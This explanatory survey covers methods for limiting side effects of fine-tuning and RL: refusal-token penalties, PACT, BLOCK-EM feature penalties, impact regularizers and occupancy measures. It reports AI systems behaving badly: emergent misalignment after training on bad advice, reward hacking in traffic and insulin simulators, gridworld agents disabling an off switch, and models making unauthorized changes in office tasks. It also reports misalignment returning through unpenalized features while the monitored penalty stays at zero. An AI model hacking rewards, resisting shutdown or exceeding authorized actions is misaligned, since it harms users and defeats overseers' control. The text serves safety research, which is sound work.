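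In the safety experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model had to stay close, in KL divergence, to a helpful but unsafe model on ordinary instructions. The probability it gave to a refusal also had to be at least a set minimum on every unsafe prompt and at most a set maximum on every safe one. On test data, the pointwise version had smaller severe violations and stayed closer to the helpful model.

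| Method | Average violation score in the worst 5 percent | KL divergence on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed penalty** | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| **Average limit** | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| **Pointwise limits** | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The pointwise model refused all the unsafe test prompts and lost 5 percent of its win rate on ordinary instructions. Models trained with an average limit or one of the other methods lost 9 percent when they reached full refusal. In an experiment on ranking search results, tightening the average limit or raising the fixed penalty improved typical examples but left the largest violations almost unchanged. Both changes put extra pressure on all examples, and it mostly affected the easy ones.

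The benefit was less complete when a model had to decide whether to call a software tool. Pointwise limits nearly halved the worst violations compared with an average limit. The KL divergence was slightly higher, 7.5 instead of 7, but the difference was within the margin of error. All three experiments used small models. A new prompt also has no multiplier of its own, so protection on new prompts depends on how well the training generalizes.

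### Missing and mistaken costs

Like moment constraints, thresholds don't limit behaviour that nobody listed. The 14 categories in *Safe RLHF* include violence, privacy violations and self-harm, but not flattery or worse French, so only the KL penalty and the supervised loss limit those changes. Pointwise and chance constraints also miss them, because they apply the same cost function more strictly.

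A cost model can also mis-score behaviour it is meant to cover. Pandit and colleagues give two safe answers that the Safe RLHF cost model scored as unsafe. One told a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. The other refused to help steal government data and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". The scores seem to reflect the words instead of their meaning. A constraint based on such scores can discourage good refusals.

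They trace part of the problem to the training data, where five answers to one prompt give five safety labels but ten pairwise comparisons. Comparisons that rank one safe answer as more harmful than another can push the first answer's score above zero despite its safe label. In Dai and colleagues' own tests, the cost models classified between 84.5 and 95.6 percent of answers correctly.

The scorer's accuracy can fall further during RL, as the model starts to write answers unlike those the scorer learned from. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reward model agreed with a stronger judge on 75.91 percent of comparisons when answers used only tokens that its training data supported in that context. Agreement fell to 58.10 percent for other answers, which became more common as training went on. Safe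 RLHF's cost model also learns from human comparisons, so it probably has the same weakness. If it scores some harmful answers as safe and they earn a high reward, training can make them more common while the measured cost stays below the limit.

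## Penalties on selected tokens and internal features

A cost limit depends on a scorer that evaluates whole answers and can make mistakes. A developer can avoid using a scorer by constraining something in the model that accompanies the side effect, such as the probability of the words that open a refusal or the strength of an internal feature. The constraint is an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective that compares only a few chosen quantities with their values in the reference model.

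### The first tokens of a reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that refusals depend heavily on how an answer starts. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, answered 68.6 percent of these requests harmfully, but only 2.1 percent when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Fine-tuning easily removes these openings. When the researchers trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, its predictions for the first few tokens changed most, and six updates raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent.

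They designed a loss that slows learning at the start of an answer. It multiplies the usual gradient for each token by

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+\left(\pi(y_t\mid h_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid h_t)\right)^{\beta_t}}.$$

At the start of training the ratio is 1, so the weight is also 1. When a token becomes ten times as likely as it was in the reference model, the weight falls to 0.89 for β = 0.1, 0.48 for β = 0.5 and 0.02 for β = 2. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They also tried the same β at every position. The table gives percentages for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which solved 25.5 percent of the maths problems before training.

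| Constraint | Harmful answers after training on harmful examples | Maths problems solved after training on maths |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 88.9 | 41.7 |
| **Strong on the first five tokens** | 4.6 | 37.4 |
| **β = 0.1 everywhere** | 86.2 | 39.4 |
| **β = 0.5 everywhere** | 7.2 | 34.8 |
| **β = 2 everywhere** | 0.5 | 2.1 |

A strong constraint on every token kept the model safe but ruined its performance in maths. Constraining only five tokens kept it nearly as safe and preserved most of the gain in maths.

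Part of the reported benefit on harmless data came from raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, which the team did because the weight offers no protection until the probabilities have moved. Plain fine-tuning on summaries of conversations raised the rate of harmful answers to 23.4 percent. The rate was 3.8 percent with the gradual start alone, 23.1 percent with the constraint alone, and 3.2 percent with both. The constraint mattered much more in fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, where the gradual start alone had no effect.

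The constraint holds the opening of each answer in place, but it also preserves the reference model's tendency to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original Llama model went on to give harmful content 42.1 percent of the time.

### PACT

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, select tokens by what they are instead of where they appear. Their method, PACT, needs a model with safety training and the base model it came from. The safety-trained model answers a set of harmful requests. Both models then read these answers and predict the next token at each position. Each token v in the vocabulary gets the score

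$$d(v)=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid h_t)-\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid h_t)\big],$$

the average amount by which safety training has raised its probability. PACT constrains the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also "can", "or" and the comma.

To test whether these tokens matter, the team raised their scores in the base Qwen model at every step of generation, which made each about 148 times as likely relative to other tokens. The rate of harmful answers fell from 33.5 to 0.5 percent. Banning the 50 tokens raised it to 41.5 percent, while boosting or banning random tokens hardly changed it. All the prompts were harmful, so the test can't show whether the boosted model also refused harmless requests.

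#### The loss

PACT adds a forward KL penalty over the set S of selected tokens to the ordinary supervised loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\sum_{v\in S}\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\ln\frac{\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\tilde\pi(v)}\right],\qquad \tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,d(v)}{\sum_{u\in S}\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)\,d(u)}.$$

The main experiments use β = 3. The weights d(v) make the most important tokens count for more. They apply only to the reference model's side, so the penalty isn't zero even at the start of training, and it pushes the model towards the tokens with high scores.

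The paper says that the fine-tuned model's distribution is also restricted to S, but not whether its probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one, which can greatly change the penalty. Suppose S contains only "I" and "cannot", with equal weights, and fine-tuning lowers their probabilities from 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.03 and 0.01. With rescaling, both models give 0.75 and 0.25, so the penalty stays at zero even though the two tokens have become ten times rarer. Without rescaling, the penalty rises by 2.3 nats, but it also discourages every token outside S, including the numbers in a maths answer. In the experiments, the scores of the selected tokens stayed much closer to their original values than under plain fine-tuning. Anyone reusing the method would need to check which version the published code computes.

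PACT also changes the reference model's input. The penalty applies to the training examples, some of which are harmful. Given a harmful request and half of a harmful answer, the reference model also becomes less likely to refuse, so it is a poor guide where the developer needs one. PACT therefore runs the reference model a second time without the user's request and mixes the two sets of token scores. The share of the second set depends on how widely each model spreads its probability over S. By the paper's formula, that share is between about 27 and 73 percent for the first tokens of an answer and shrinks later in the answer.

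#### Results

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful examples. They compared PACT with the five-token constraint, Safe LoRA, and AsFT, which penalizes weight changes that lead away from a region it identifies as safe. Each cell gives the percentage of correct task answers, followed by the percentage of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

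| Method | Maths | Sentiment | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 56.6 / 7.0 | 87.2 / 7.0 | 83.2 / 7.0 |
| **Plain fine-tuning** | 81.7 / 94.5 | 95.9 / 95.0 | 89.9 / 95.0 |
| **First-five-token constraint** | 56.0 / 80.0 | 92.3 / 45.5 | 89.3 / 45.5 |
| **Safe LoRA** | 73.7 / 44.5 | 92.6 / 95.0 | 91.1 / 95.0 |
| **AsFT** | 80.5 / 48.0 | 95.4 / 93.5 | 89.1 / 70.5 |
| **PACT** | 80.9 / 29.5 | 92.8 / 20.5 | 89.1 / 13.5 |

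PACT was the safest method on all three tasks, and its models learned nearly as much as with plain fine-tuning, though they still gave two to four times as many harmful answers as the original model. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on maths data with PACT, none of its HarmBench answers were harmful. When the news data contained no harmful examples, there was little harm to prevent, and PACT reduced harmful answers from 8 percent to 6 while lowering accuracy by 2.3 points.

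The PACT paper's tests suggest that the method's success is not due to the narrowness of its penalty. Using the news data, the team started with a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary and added PACT's parts one at a time.

| Version | Correct task answers | Harmful answers on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| **KL penalty on all tokens** | 89.3 | 73.0 |
| **Only the 50 selected tokens** | 88.5 | 69.0 |
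| **Weights added** | 89.2 | 51.5 |
| **Reference without the request added** | 88.7 | 10.5 |
| **Less of that reference later in the answer** | 89.1 | 13.5 |

On this benchmark, limiting the penalty to 50 tokens removed only 4 points of harm (11 on another benchmark), while changing the reference model's input removed 41. The table doesn't include a penalty on all tokens with that changed input, so it is unclear how much the selection of tokens contributes. This task also can't show whether a narrow penalty leaves more room for the intended change, because the penalty on all tokens had barely reduced accuracy.

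Token penalties suit side effects with a characteristic vocabulary, such as refusals. Emergent misalignment mostly lacks one. When a user asks for ways to make money, a good answer and a proposal to rob a bank can use the same common words, and the reference model wouldn't have refused the question anyway. To constrain that kind of change, a developer needs to act on something closer to its cause.

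### Features inside the model

The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o came from a sparse autoencoder, which works on one layer of a model at a time. At that layer, the signal for one token is a long list of numbers h. The autoencoder is a small network, trained separately, that approximates h as a sum

$$h\approx\sum_k z_k\,d_k,$$

where each d_k is a fixed direction and each z_k is the strength of that feature on this token. The strengths are never negative, and training keeps most of them at zero. There are far more features than numbers in h. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the autoencoder discussed below has about 131,000 features for signals of 4,096 numbers.

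*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses such features to prevent emergent misalignment. It finds the responsible features once and penalizes them during later fine-tuning, whereas the "toxic persona" experiments steered models after training.

### Selecting 20 features

Selecting the features requires an example of the side effect. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned the Llama model on incorrect financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned. They then compared it with the original model at layer 20 of 32. They used 44 general prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and selected features in three stages.

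1. **Change in strength.** They measured each feature's average strength in both models and kept the 250 that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. **Steering at a fixed strength.** They added each feature's direction to the original model's signals, or subtracted it if the feature had fallen, and measured how much misalignment this induced. They then pushed the misaligned model the opposite way and measured how much misalignment this repaired. Up to 80 features with the largest combined effects went through.
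3. **Steering at the best strength.** Some features need a harder push than others, and too hard a push makes the model incoherent. For each feature they therefore tried a range of strengths and used the largest that kept incoherent answers at or below 10 percent. The final set contained the 20 features with the largest repair effects among those that could both induce and repair misalignment.

The added vectors are large. In the second stage, the vector added to the original model's activations was 70 percent as long as a typical activation at that layer.

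Steering matters because many features change along with misalignment without causing it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu skipped the two steering stages and penalized the 20 features that had changed most, misalignment fell only partly. Penalizing 20 random features didn't reduce it. Other work also suggests that a small set of features can be enough to target. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that only 7 to 27 percent of features changed when models were fine-tuned on good or bad advice, and that a small fraction of those accounted for most of the change. Features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play grew stronger, while features for refusal and empathetic language grew weaker.

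### The one-sided penalty

BLOCK-EM adds λ times the following loss to the supervised loss:

$$L_{\text{block}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max\big(0,\,z_k-z_k^{\text{ref}}\big)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max\big(0,\,z_k^{\text{ref}}-z_k\big)^2\right].$$

K⁺ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and K⁻ contains those that fall. At each step, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same training example to provide the reference strengths. If a K⁺ feature has a strength of 0.50 in the reference model, a rise to 0.51 gives a penalty of 0.0001, and a fall gives no penalty. At λ = 13,000, that rise would add 1.3 to the loss if it occurred on every token.

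The penalty is narrow because it compares only 20 numbers per token, and only on the answers in the training data. It can still protect answers to unrelated questions if misalignment works through the same features regardless of the question.

The direction of each feature mattered. Randomly swapping features between K⁺ and K⁻ weakened the protection considerably, as did using only one group. Misalignment also dropped sharply once the set grew from 10 to about 13 features. Penalizing only the three added features had a weak effect, so the drop came from covering enough features together.

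### Results after one pass through the data

Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice made 40 percent of the model's answers to 29 new general prompts misaligned, compared with none before training. The figure was 21 percent with λ = 1,000 and 2.8 percent with λ = 100,000, but at the higher setting 12 percent of answers were incoherent. When the layers after layer 20 were also frozen, misalignment fell from 38 to 3 percent and incoherence stayed near its level without the penalty.

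Penalising the 20 features found with financial advice also reduced emergent misalignment in other domains. Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied the penalty while training on six domains of bad advice or insecure code. At λ = 13,000, emergent misalignment fell by 93 percent on average relative to training without the penalty. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the rate of the trained behaviour, such as bad legal advice on legal questions, fell by 4.14 percent in relative terms.

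A set of 42 features, drawn from several misaligned models, worked even better. The paper gives inconsistent figures for this set, but in all of them misalignment falls by at least 95 percent and the trained behaviour becomes more common. The full procedure also reduced misalignment in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

In the same six domains, KL penalties with strengths from 0.01 to 1 typically weakened the trained behaviour more than BLOCK-EM did for a similar reduction in misalignment. This agrees with the results of Kaczér and colleagues. BLOCK-EM also gave a better trade-off than inoculation prompting and than steering during or after training.

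The comparison favours BLOCK-EM in one respect, because its developers had already produced the side effect and chose the features using prompts that reveal it, while a KL penalty requires neither step. The comparison also used Kaczér and colleagues' version of the penalty, and a version with anchor prompts from neighbouring fields might have done better.

### Misalignment returns with more training

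All those results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even at high values of λ. After two passes at λ = 3,000, about 32 percent of answers to the general prompts were misaligned.

The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features remained suppressed while the behaviour they had once controlled came back. Monitoring the penalty would not have revealed the behaviour's return. The researchers considered three explanations.

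| Explanation | What would have happened | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature drift** | The 20 features no longer mean what they did | Whether the autoencoder still reconstructs the signals |
| **Missing features** | Other directions at layer 20 carry the misalignment | A new search for features |
| **Later layers** | Layers 21 to 32 learn to produce misalignment by themselves | Freezing those layers |

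The evidence against feature drift is the weakest. After two passes, the autoencoder still reconstructed the signals at layer 20 well, which suggests that its features still fitted the model. But good reconstruction of the whole signal doesn't show that each feature still has the same effect on behaviour.

The penalty is computed from signals at layer 20, so its gradient changes only the weights up to that layer. The later layers train on the supervised loss alone, so changes there could plausibly have caused the misalignment seen after long training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the long training. Misalignment still returned, so it doesn't require changes in the later layers.

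They then used activation patching, which copies internal signals from one model into another while both process the same text. In one experiment, they replaced the prompt signals of a model whose misalignment had returned with those of the original model, one layer at a time. Replacements before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than those after it. In another, they replaced the signal at layer 20 for each new token of the answer. Misalignment fell from about 32 percent to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2 percent refusals. The later layers kept all their fine-tuned weights, so those weights can't produce the misalignment without the fine-tuned model's own signals from layer 20.

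Patching replaces the whole signal, so it shows where the misalignment passes but not which directions carry it. To find those directions, the researchers repeated the three-stage search, comparing the original model with the one whose misalignment had returned. They found 20 new features at layer 20 that could still induce and repair misalignment, with an average steering score of 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the old ones. The misalignment had apparently returned through different, weaker features in the same layer.

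Adding new features to the penalty, for a combined set of 100, kept misalignment lower than the original 20 did at every stage of the longer training. The size of the set may explain some of this improvement, since larger sets generally reduced misalignment more and the test didn't include a comparison with 100 features from the first search. Still, the experiments together make missing features the most likely explanation.

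### Why a blocked route leads to another

A simple calculation shows how a penalty can seem to prevent a side effect when it has only delayed it. Suppose the training loss is ½(1 − m)², where m is the strength of a broad tendency to give bad advice. This tendency depends on two internal features:

$$m=u+0.3\,v.$$

Gradient descent raises both features, u and v, and m approaches 1 at a rate proportional to 1² + 0.3² = 1.09. If a strong penalty holds u at zero, only v can rise, and the rate drops to 0.3² = 0.09. By the time ordinary training would have brought m to 0.90, the penalized model has reached only 0.17. A developer who stopped there would conclude that the penalty worked. But with about twelve times as much training, m still reaches 0.90, and the penalty stays at zero throughout.

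A real model has a third option, which is to learn only to give bad financial advice. Training doesn't seem to settle there easily. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* showed this by removing the KL penalty from a narrowly misaligned model's training. A narrow penalty removes one way of lowering the loss, but as long as the data still favours the broad solution, further training can reach it another way. Measuring the chosen features won't show whether that has happened.

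The obvious response is to block more. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed a whole group of directions instead of penalizing single features. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious. The differences between the resulting signals defined a small subspace. During fine-tuning on bad advice, the program deleted the part of each signal that lay in that subspace, at three layers:

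$$h_{\text{new}}=h-UU^{\top}h,$$

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. This is stricter than a penalty, because no gain on the task can make up for using the deleted directions.

Deleting the subspace cut general misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while deleting a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 percent. Nadaf reports that the misalignment didn't return in a second pass through the data. However, the trained behaviour also fell, from 90 percent to zero, so the method failed completely as a way to keep bad advice within one field. Nadaf notes that both measurements come from the same scale of alignment, so they aren't independent, and that the deletion may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character.

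The constraint's effect also depended on where it was applied. When Nadaf constrained the weights instead of the signals, preventing them from changing along the same subspace, general misalignment was 26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent without the constraint. However, these runs trained fewer of the model's matrices. Nadaf also cites earlier work in which a penalty on a single persona direction failed because the trait emerged along other directions during training.

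A developer who penalizes features must balance preventing side effects against allowing the intended change, much as when choosing β in a KL penalty. Penalizing twenty features left the trained behaviour almost intact, but misalignment still emerged by other routes. When the penalty covered a whole subspace, it prevented misalignment for two passes through the training data but also blocked the intended change.

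### Larger models and reinforcement learning

The BLOCK-EM experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, PACT's went up to 9 billion and Nadaf's used 14 billion. All of them used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. These experiments can't show whether a larger model would have more ways to produce the same behaviour, which would make a fixed set of features easier to avoid, or cleaner features that are easier to select.

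Some evidence suggests that directions found in a large model keep their meaning during fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 percent after training on risky financial advice. Steering the misaligned model along an honesty direction extracted from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2 or 20.8 percent, depending on the method. This makes feature drift less of a worry at that size. But the researchers steered the model after training, when no optimizer could work around the steering, so the result doesn't show whether a penalty applied during training would stay effective.

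Reinforcement learning is probably a harder test for feature penalties. In supervised fine-tuning the answers are fixed, and BLOCK-EM measures its features on the same text in every pass. In RL the model writes new answers as it changes, so it can move towards text on which the penalized features are weak but the behaviour is still bad. If the reward favours the side effect, every update also pushes it towards such text. RL runs can also last for thousands of updates. In the BLOCK-EM experiments, misalignment was back after roughly two passes through 5,900 examples, which is about 180 updates at 64 examples each.

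## Penalties on outcomes: impact regularizers and occupancy measures

The constraints described so far compare what a model writes or computes internally. A model that uses tools also changes the world, and its output probabilities are a poor measure of how much it changes. In a calendar program, the commands to cancel one meeting and to cancel the whole series may differ by a single word, and KL divergence depends only on the probability of that word.

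*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured such side effects in 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 simulated office tasks. A program compared every change the model made to emails, calendars and support tickets with a list of changes the user had authorized. In 15.2 percent of runs the model made an unauthorized change. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer's email might also comment on an internal ticket about the same problem. About half of the runs with unauthorized changes affected someone outside the organization.

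Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8 percent included an unauthorized change. The figure is 4.1 percent excluding ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first and the benchmark counts the goal as met whatever happens.

Researchers have proposed two ways to penalize outcomes during training. An impact regularizer penalizes an agent for changing its environment relative to a baseline. An occupancy penalty is based on how much the situations the agent gets into differ from those the reference model gets into.

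### The three choices in an impact regularizer

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

$$r(s_t)=r_{\text{task}}(s_t)-\lambda\,d(s_t,b_t),$$

where s_t is the state of the environment at step t. The developer has to choose a baseline state b_t, a measure of deviation d and a strength λ. Three baselines are common.

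| Baseline | What the current state is compared with |
|---|---|
| **Starting state** | The world when the agent began |
| **Inaction** | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted |
| **Stepwise inaction** | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action |

A simple measure of deviation is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. However, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out that this measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

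Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

$$d(s_t,b_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(0,\;\mathrm{reach}(b_t,s)-\mathrm{reach}(s_t,s)\big).$$

S is the set of all states. The value of reach(x, y) is γ^N, where N is the fewest steps the agent needs to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent can never get from x to y, reach(x, y) is zero.

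### A vase and a dish of sushi

Suppose a robot stands beside a conveyor belt with two squares. At each step, the belt moves an object from the first square to the second, or from the second off the end for good. The robot can lift an object from either square onto a shelf, or put it back on the first square. Each action takes one step. The object therefore has four possible states. Let γ be 0.9 and λ be 1.

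In the first case, the object is a vase that breaks at the end of the belt, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for lifting it off. Under the inaction baseline, the vase would have broken after two steps. From the shelf, the robot could still reach the broken state in three steps, so that state's reachability is 0.9³, or 0.729, compared with 1 in the baseline. The deviation is (1 − 0.729)/4, or about 0.07.

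The robot receives this penalty at every step while the vase is safe. In a 20-step episode, the penalty from the second step onwards totals about 1.29 if the robot leaves the vase on the shelf, but only about 0.07 if it puts the vase back right after collecting the reward, because the penalty stops once the vase breaks. The best policy is therefore to rescue the vase and then destroy it, which researchers call offsetting.

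Suppose the vase is replaced with a dish of sushi that a customer will eat at the end of the belt, and the baseline is the starting state. If the robot does nothing, the customer eats the sushi, and the robot can no longer return the dish to either square or to the shelf. The deviation is then (1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4, or 0.70. Moving the dish to the shelf reduces the deviation to 0.07, so the penalty encourages the robot to take the customer's food.

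| Baseline | Vase stays on the shelf | Vase goes back and breaks | Customer eats | Robot takes the dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting state** | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| **Inaction** | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| **Stepwise inaction** | 0 | 0.68, once | 0 | 0.07, once |

The first two rows give the penalty at each step once the object has come to rest. Stepwise inaction penalizes each action only once, so the robot has no reason to undo its task. However, the penalty must account for later effects. Immediately after the robot puts the vase back on the belt, the deviation is only 0.025. The penalty of 0.68 comes from simulating both futures until the vase breaks in one of them.

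Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, which inspired this example, showed the same pattern. Agents penalized for relative reachability took the sushi with the starting-state baseline, and put the vase back on the belt with the inaction baseline and discounting. The stepwise inaction baseline avoided both problems. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty that scored best on a hidden measure of the desired behaviour, so a developer without such a measure could do worse.

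### What the baseline and the measure can miss

Stepwise inaction is also a flawed baseline when doing nothing is dangerous, as it is for an agent driving a car. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road the baseline is always a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

Undoing an effect is sometimes right, too. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. Stepwise inaction penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door and doesn't reduce the penalty if it closes the door again, so the agent has no incentive to close it.

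The measure of deviation may also not reflect how harmful a change is. In another of their examples, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a larger amount of oxygen. Changing λ doesn't help, because the agent shuts the plant down if λ is high and still chooses the poison if λ is lower.

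Even with a good measure, λ can be hard to set. A cautious developer might start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good values may be so narrow that one step takes the agent from doing nothing to causing harm.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures changes in what the agent could achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ as the action of doing nothing, the reward becomes

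$$r_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 8 and 2 if the agent does nothing. If breaking a machine would change these values to 10, 5 and 1, the penalty is λ times 4/20, or 0.2λ.

The auxiliary goals don't have to describe any known side effect. Breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including some that people care about but never wrote down. In one gridworld, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

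AUP therefore lies between narrow and broad constraints. It can penalize effects that nobody listed, which a cap on one chosen side effect can't do. But it ignores any change that leaves the auxiliary goals equally attainable, whereas a KL penalty applies to every change in the output distribution. This gives the agent more freedom to do its task in a new way, but AUP can also miss harms such as insulting a customer, which need not reduce the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals.

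The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If an agent is about to be shut down, disabling the off switch preserves its ability to pursue almost any goal. Penalizing all changes in ability discourages this, whereas penalizing only losses would allow it.

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small gridworlds. In each one, the agent had to avoid a particular mistake.

| Method | Crate pushed into a corner | Person bumped into | Off switch disabled | Rescued vase put back | Moving pallet blocked |
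|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No penalty** | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| **Relative reachability, inaction baseline** | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| **AUP, stepwise inaction** | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| **AUP, inaction baseline** | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| **AUP, starting-state baseline** | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
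| **AUP, losses only** | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| **AUP without a model of the world** | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

All the penalized agents except the last had a perfect model of their world and used it to look nine steps ahead. The agent in the last row compared only the next step, which captured little of the effect of disabling the switch because shutdown came two steps after the start. With a discount factor of 0.996, the one-step difference for the goal of staying switched on is 1, while the difference between staying on and being off is 250.

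When the penalty strength λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, but it also ended the episode, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable and incurred the full penalty of λ.

### A larger test in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. Agents earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The side-effect score measured how much they disturbed green patterns, which had no effect on the reward.

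Learning many random goals would have taken too long in such a large world, so the team used only one. The agent first explored at random, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The comparison agent used PPO without a penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| **Build patterns, few green cells** | Higher | 28% |
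| **Build patterns, more green cells** | Lower | 63% |
| **Build patterns, new cells appear at random** | 111% | 39% |
| **Remove red cells** | Similar | About 75% |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks without a consistent loss of reward, a good result for an auxiliary goal with no deliberate connection to the green cells. But most of the side effects remained in two of those tasks. The team also tested each agent in the same environments it had trained in, usually eight per task. In a separate sweep on the easiest task, side effects tended to increase with the number of environments, although they stayed below PPO's.

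A simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state led to fewer side effects in two of the static tasks, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent trained with this penalty usually wandered and earned nothing. The strength of the AUP penalty also had to be set carefully. At λ = 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

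### Occupancy measures

An occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over time. For a policy π, it is

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big],$$

so later visits count less. A policy's average reward, discounted in the same way, depends only on this distribution.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses occupancy measures to limit reward hacking. The reward used in training is a proxy for a true reward that the developer can't fully specify. A reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. In the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when training on such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

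For example, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. In a traffic simulator, agents trained to maximize average speed blocked the slip roads onto a highway. Traffic on the highway then moved faster, while the cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

Penalizing changes in the agent's actions may not prevent side effects, because small changes can add up. In a simulator of patients with diabetes, a proxy reward placed too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy in any given situation, but its patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

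A small KL divergence at each step can allow a large change in outcome. Suppose a quantity starts at zero, and a reference controller raises or lowers it by one unit at each step with equal probability. A fine-tuned controller raises it with probability 0.55. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.005 nats per step. After 400 steps, the quantity averages 40 under the fine-tuned controller, compared with zero under the reference controller, with a standard deviation of 20.

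The divergence summed over all 400 steps is 2 nats, so a penalty on whole episodes would detect the drift. But 400 equally large shifts between equivalent actions would also add up to 2 nats, even though they leave the world unchanged. A penalty on the distribution of states distinguishes the two cases.

### The chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence,

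$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1\right].$$

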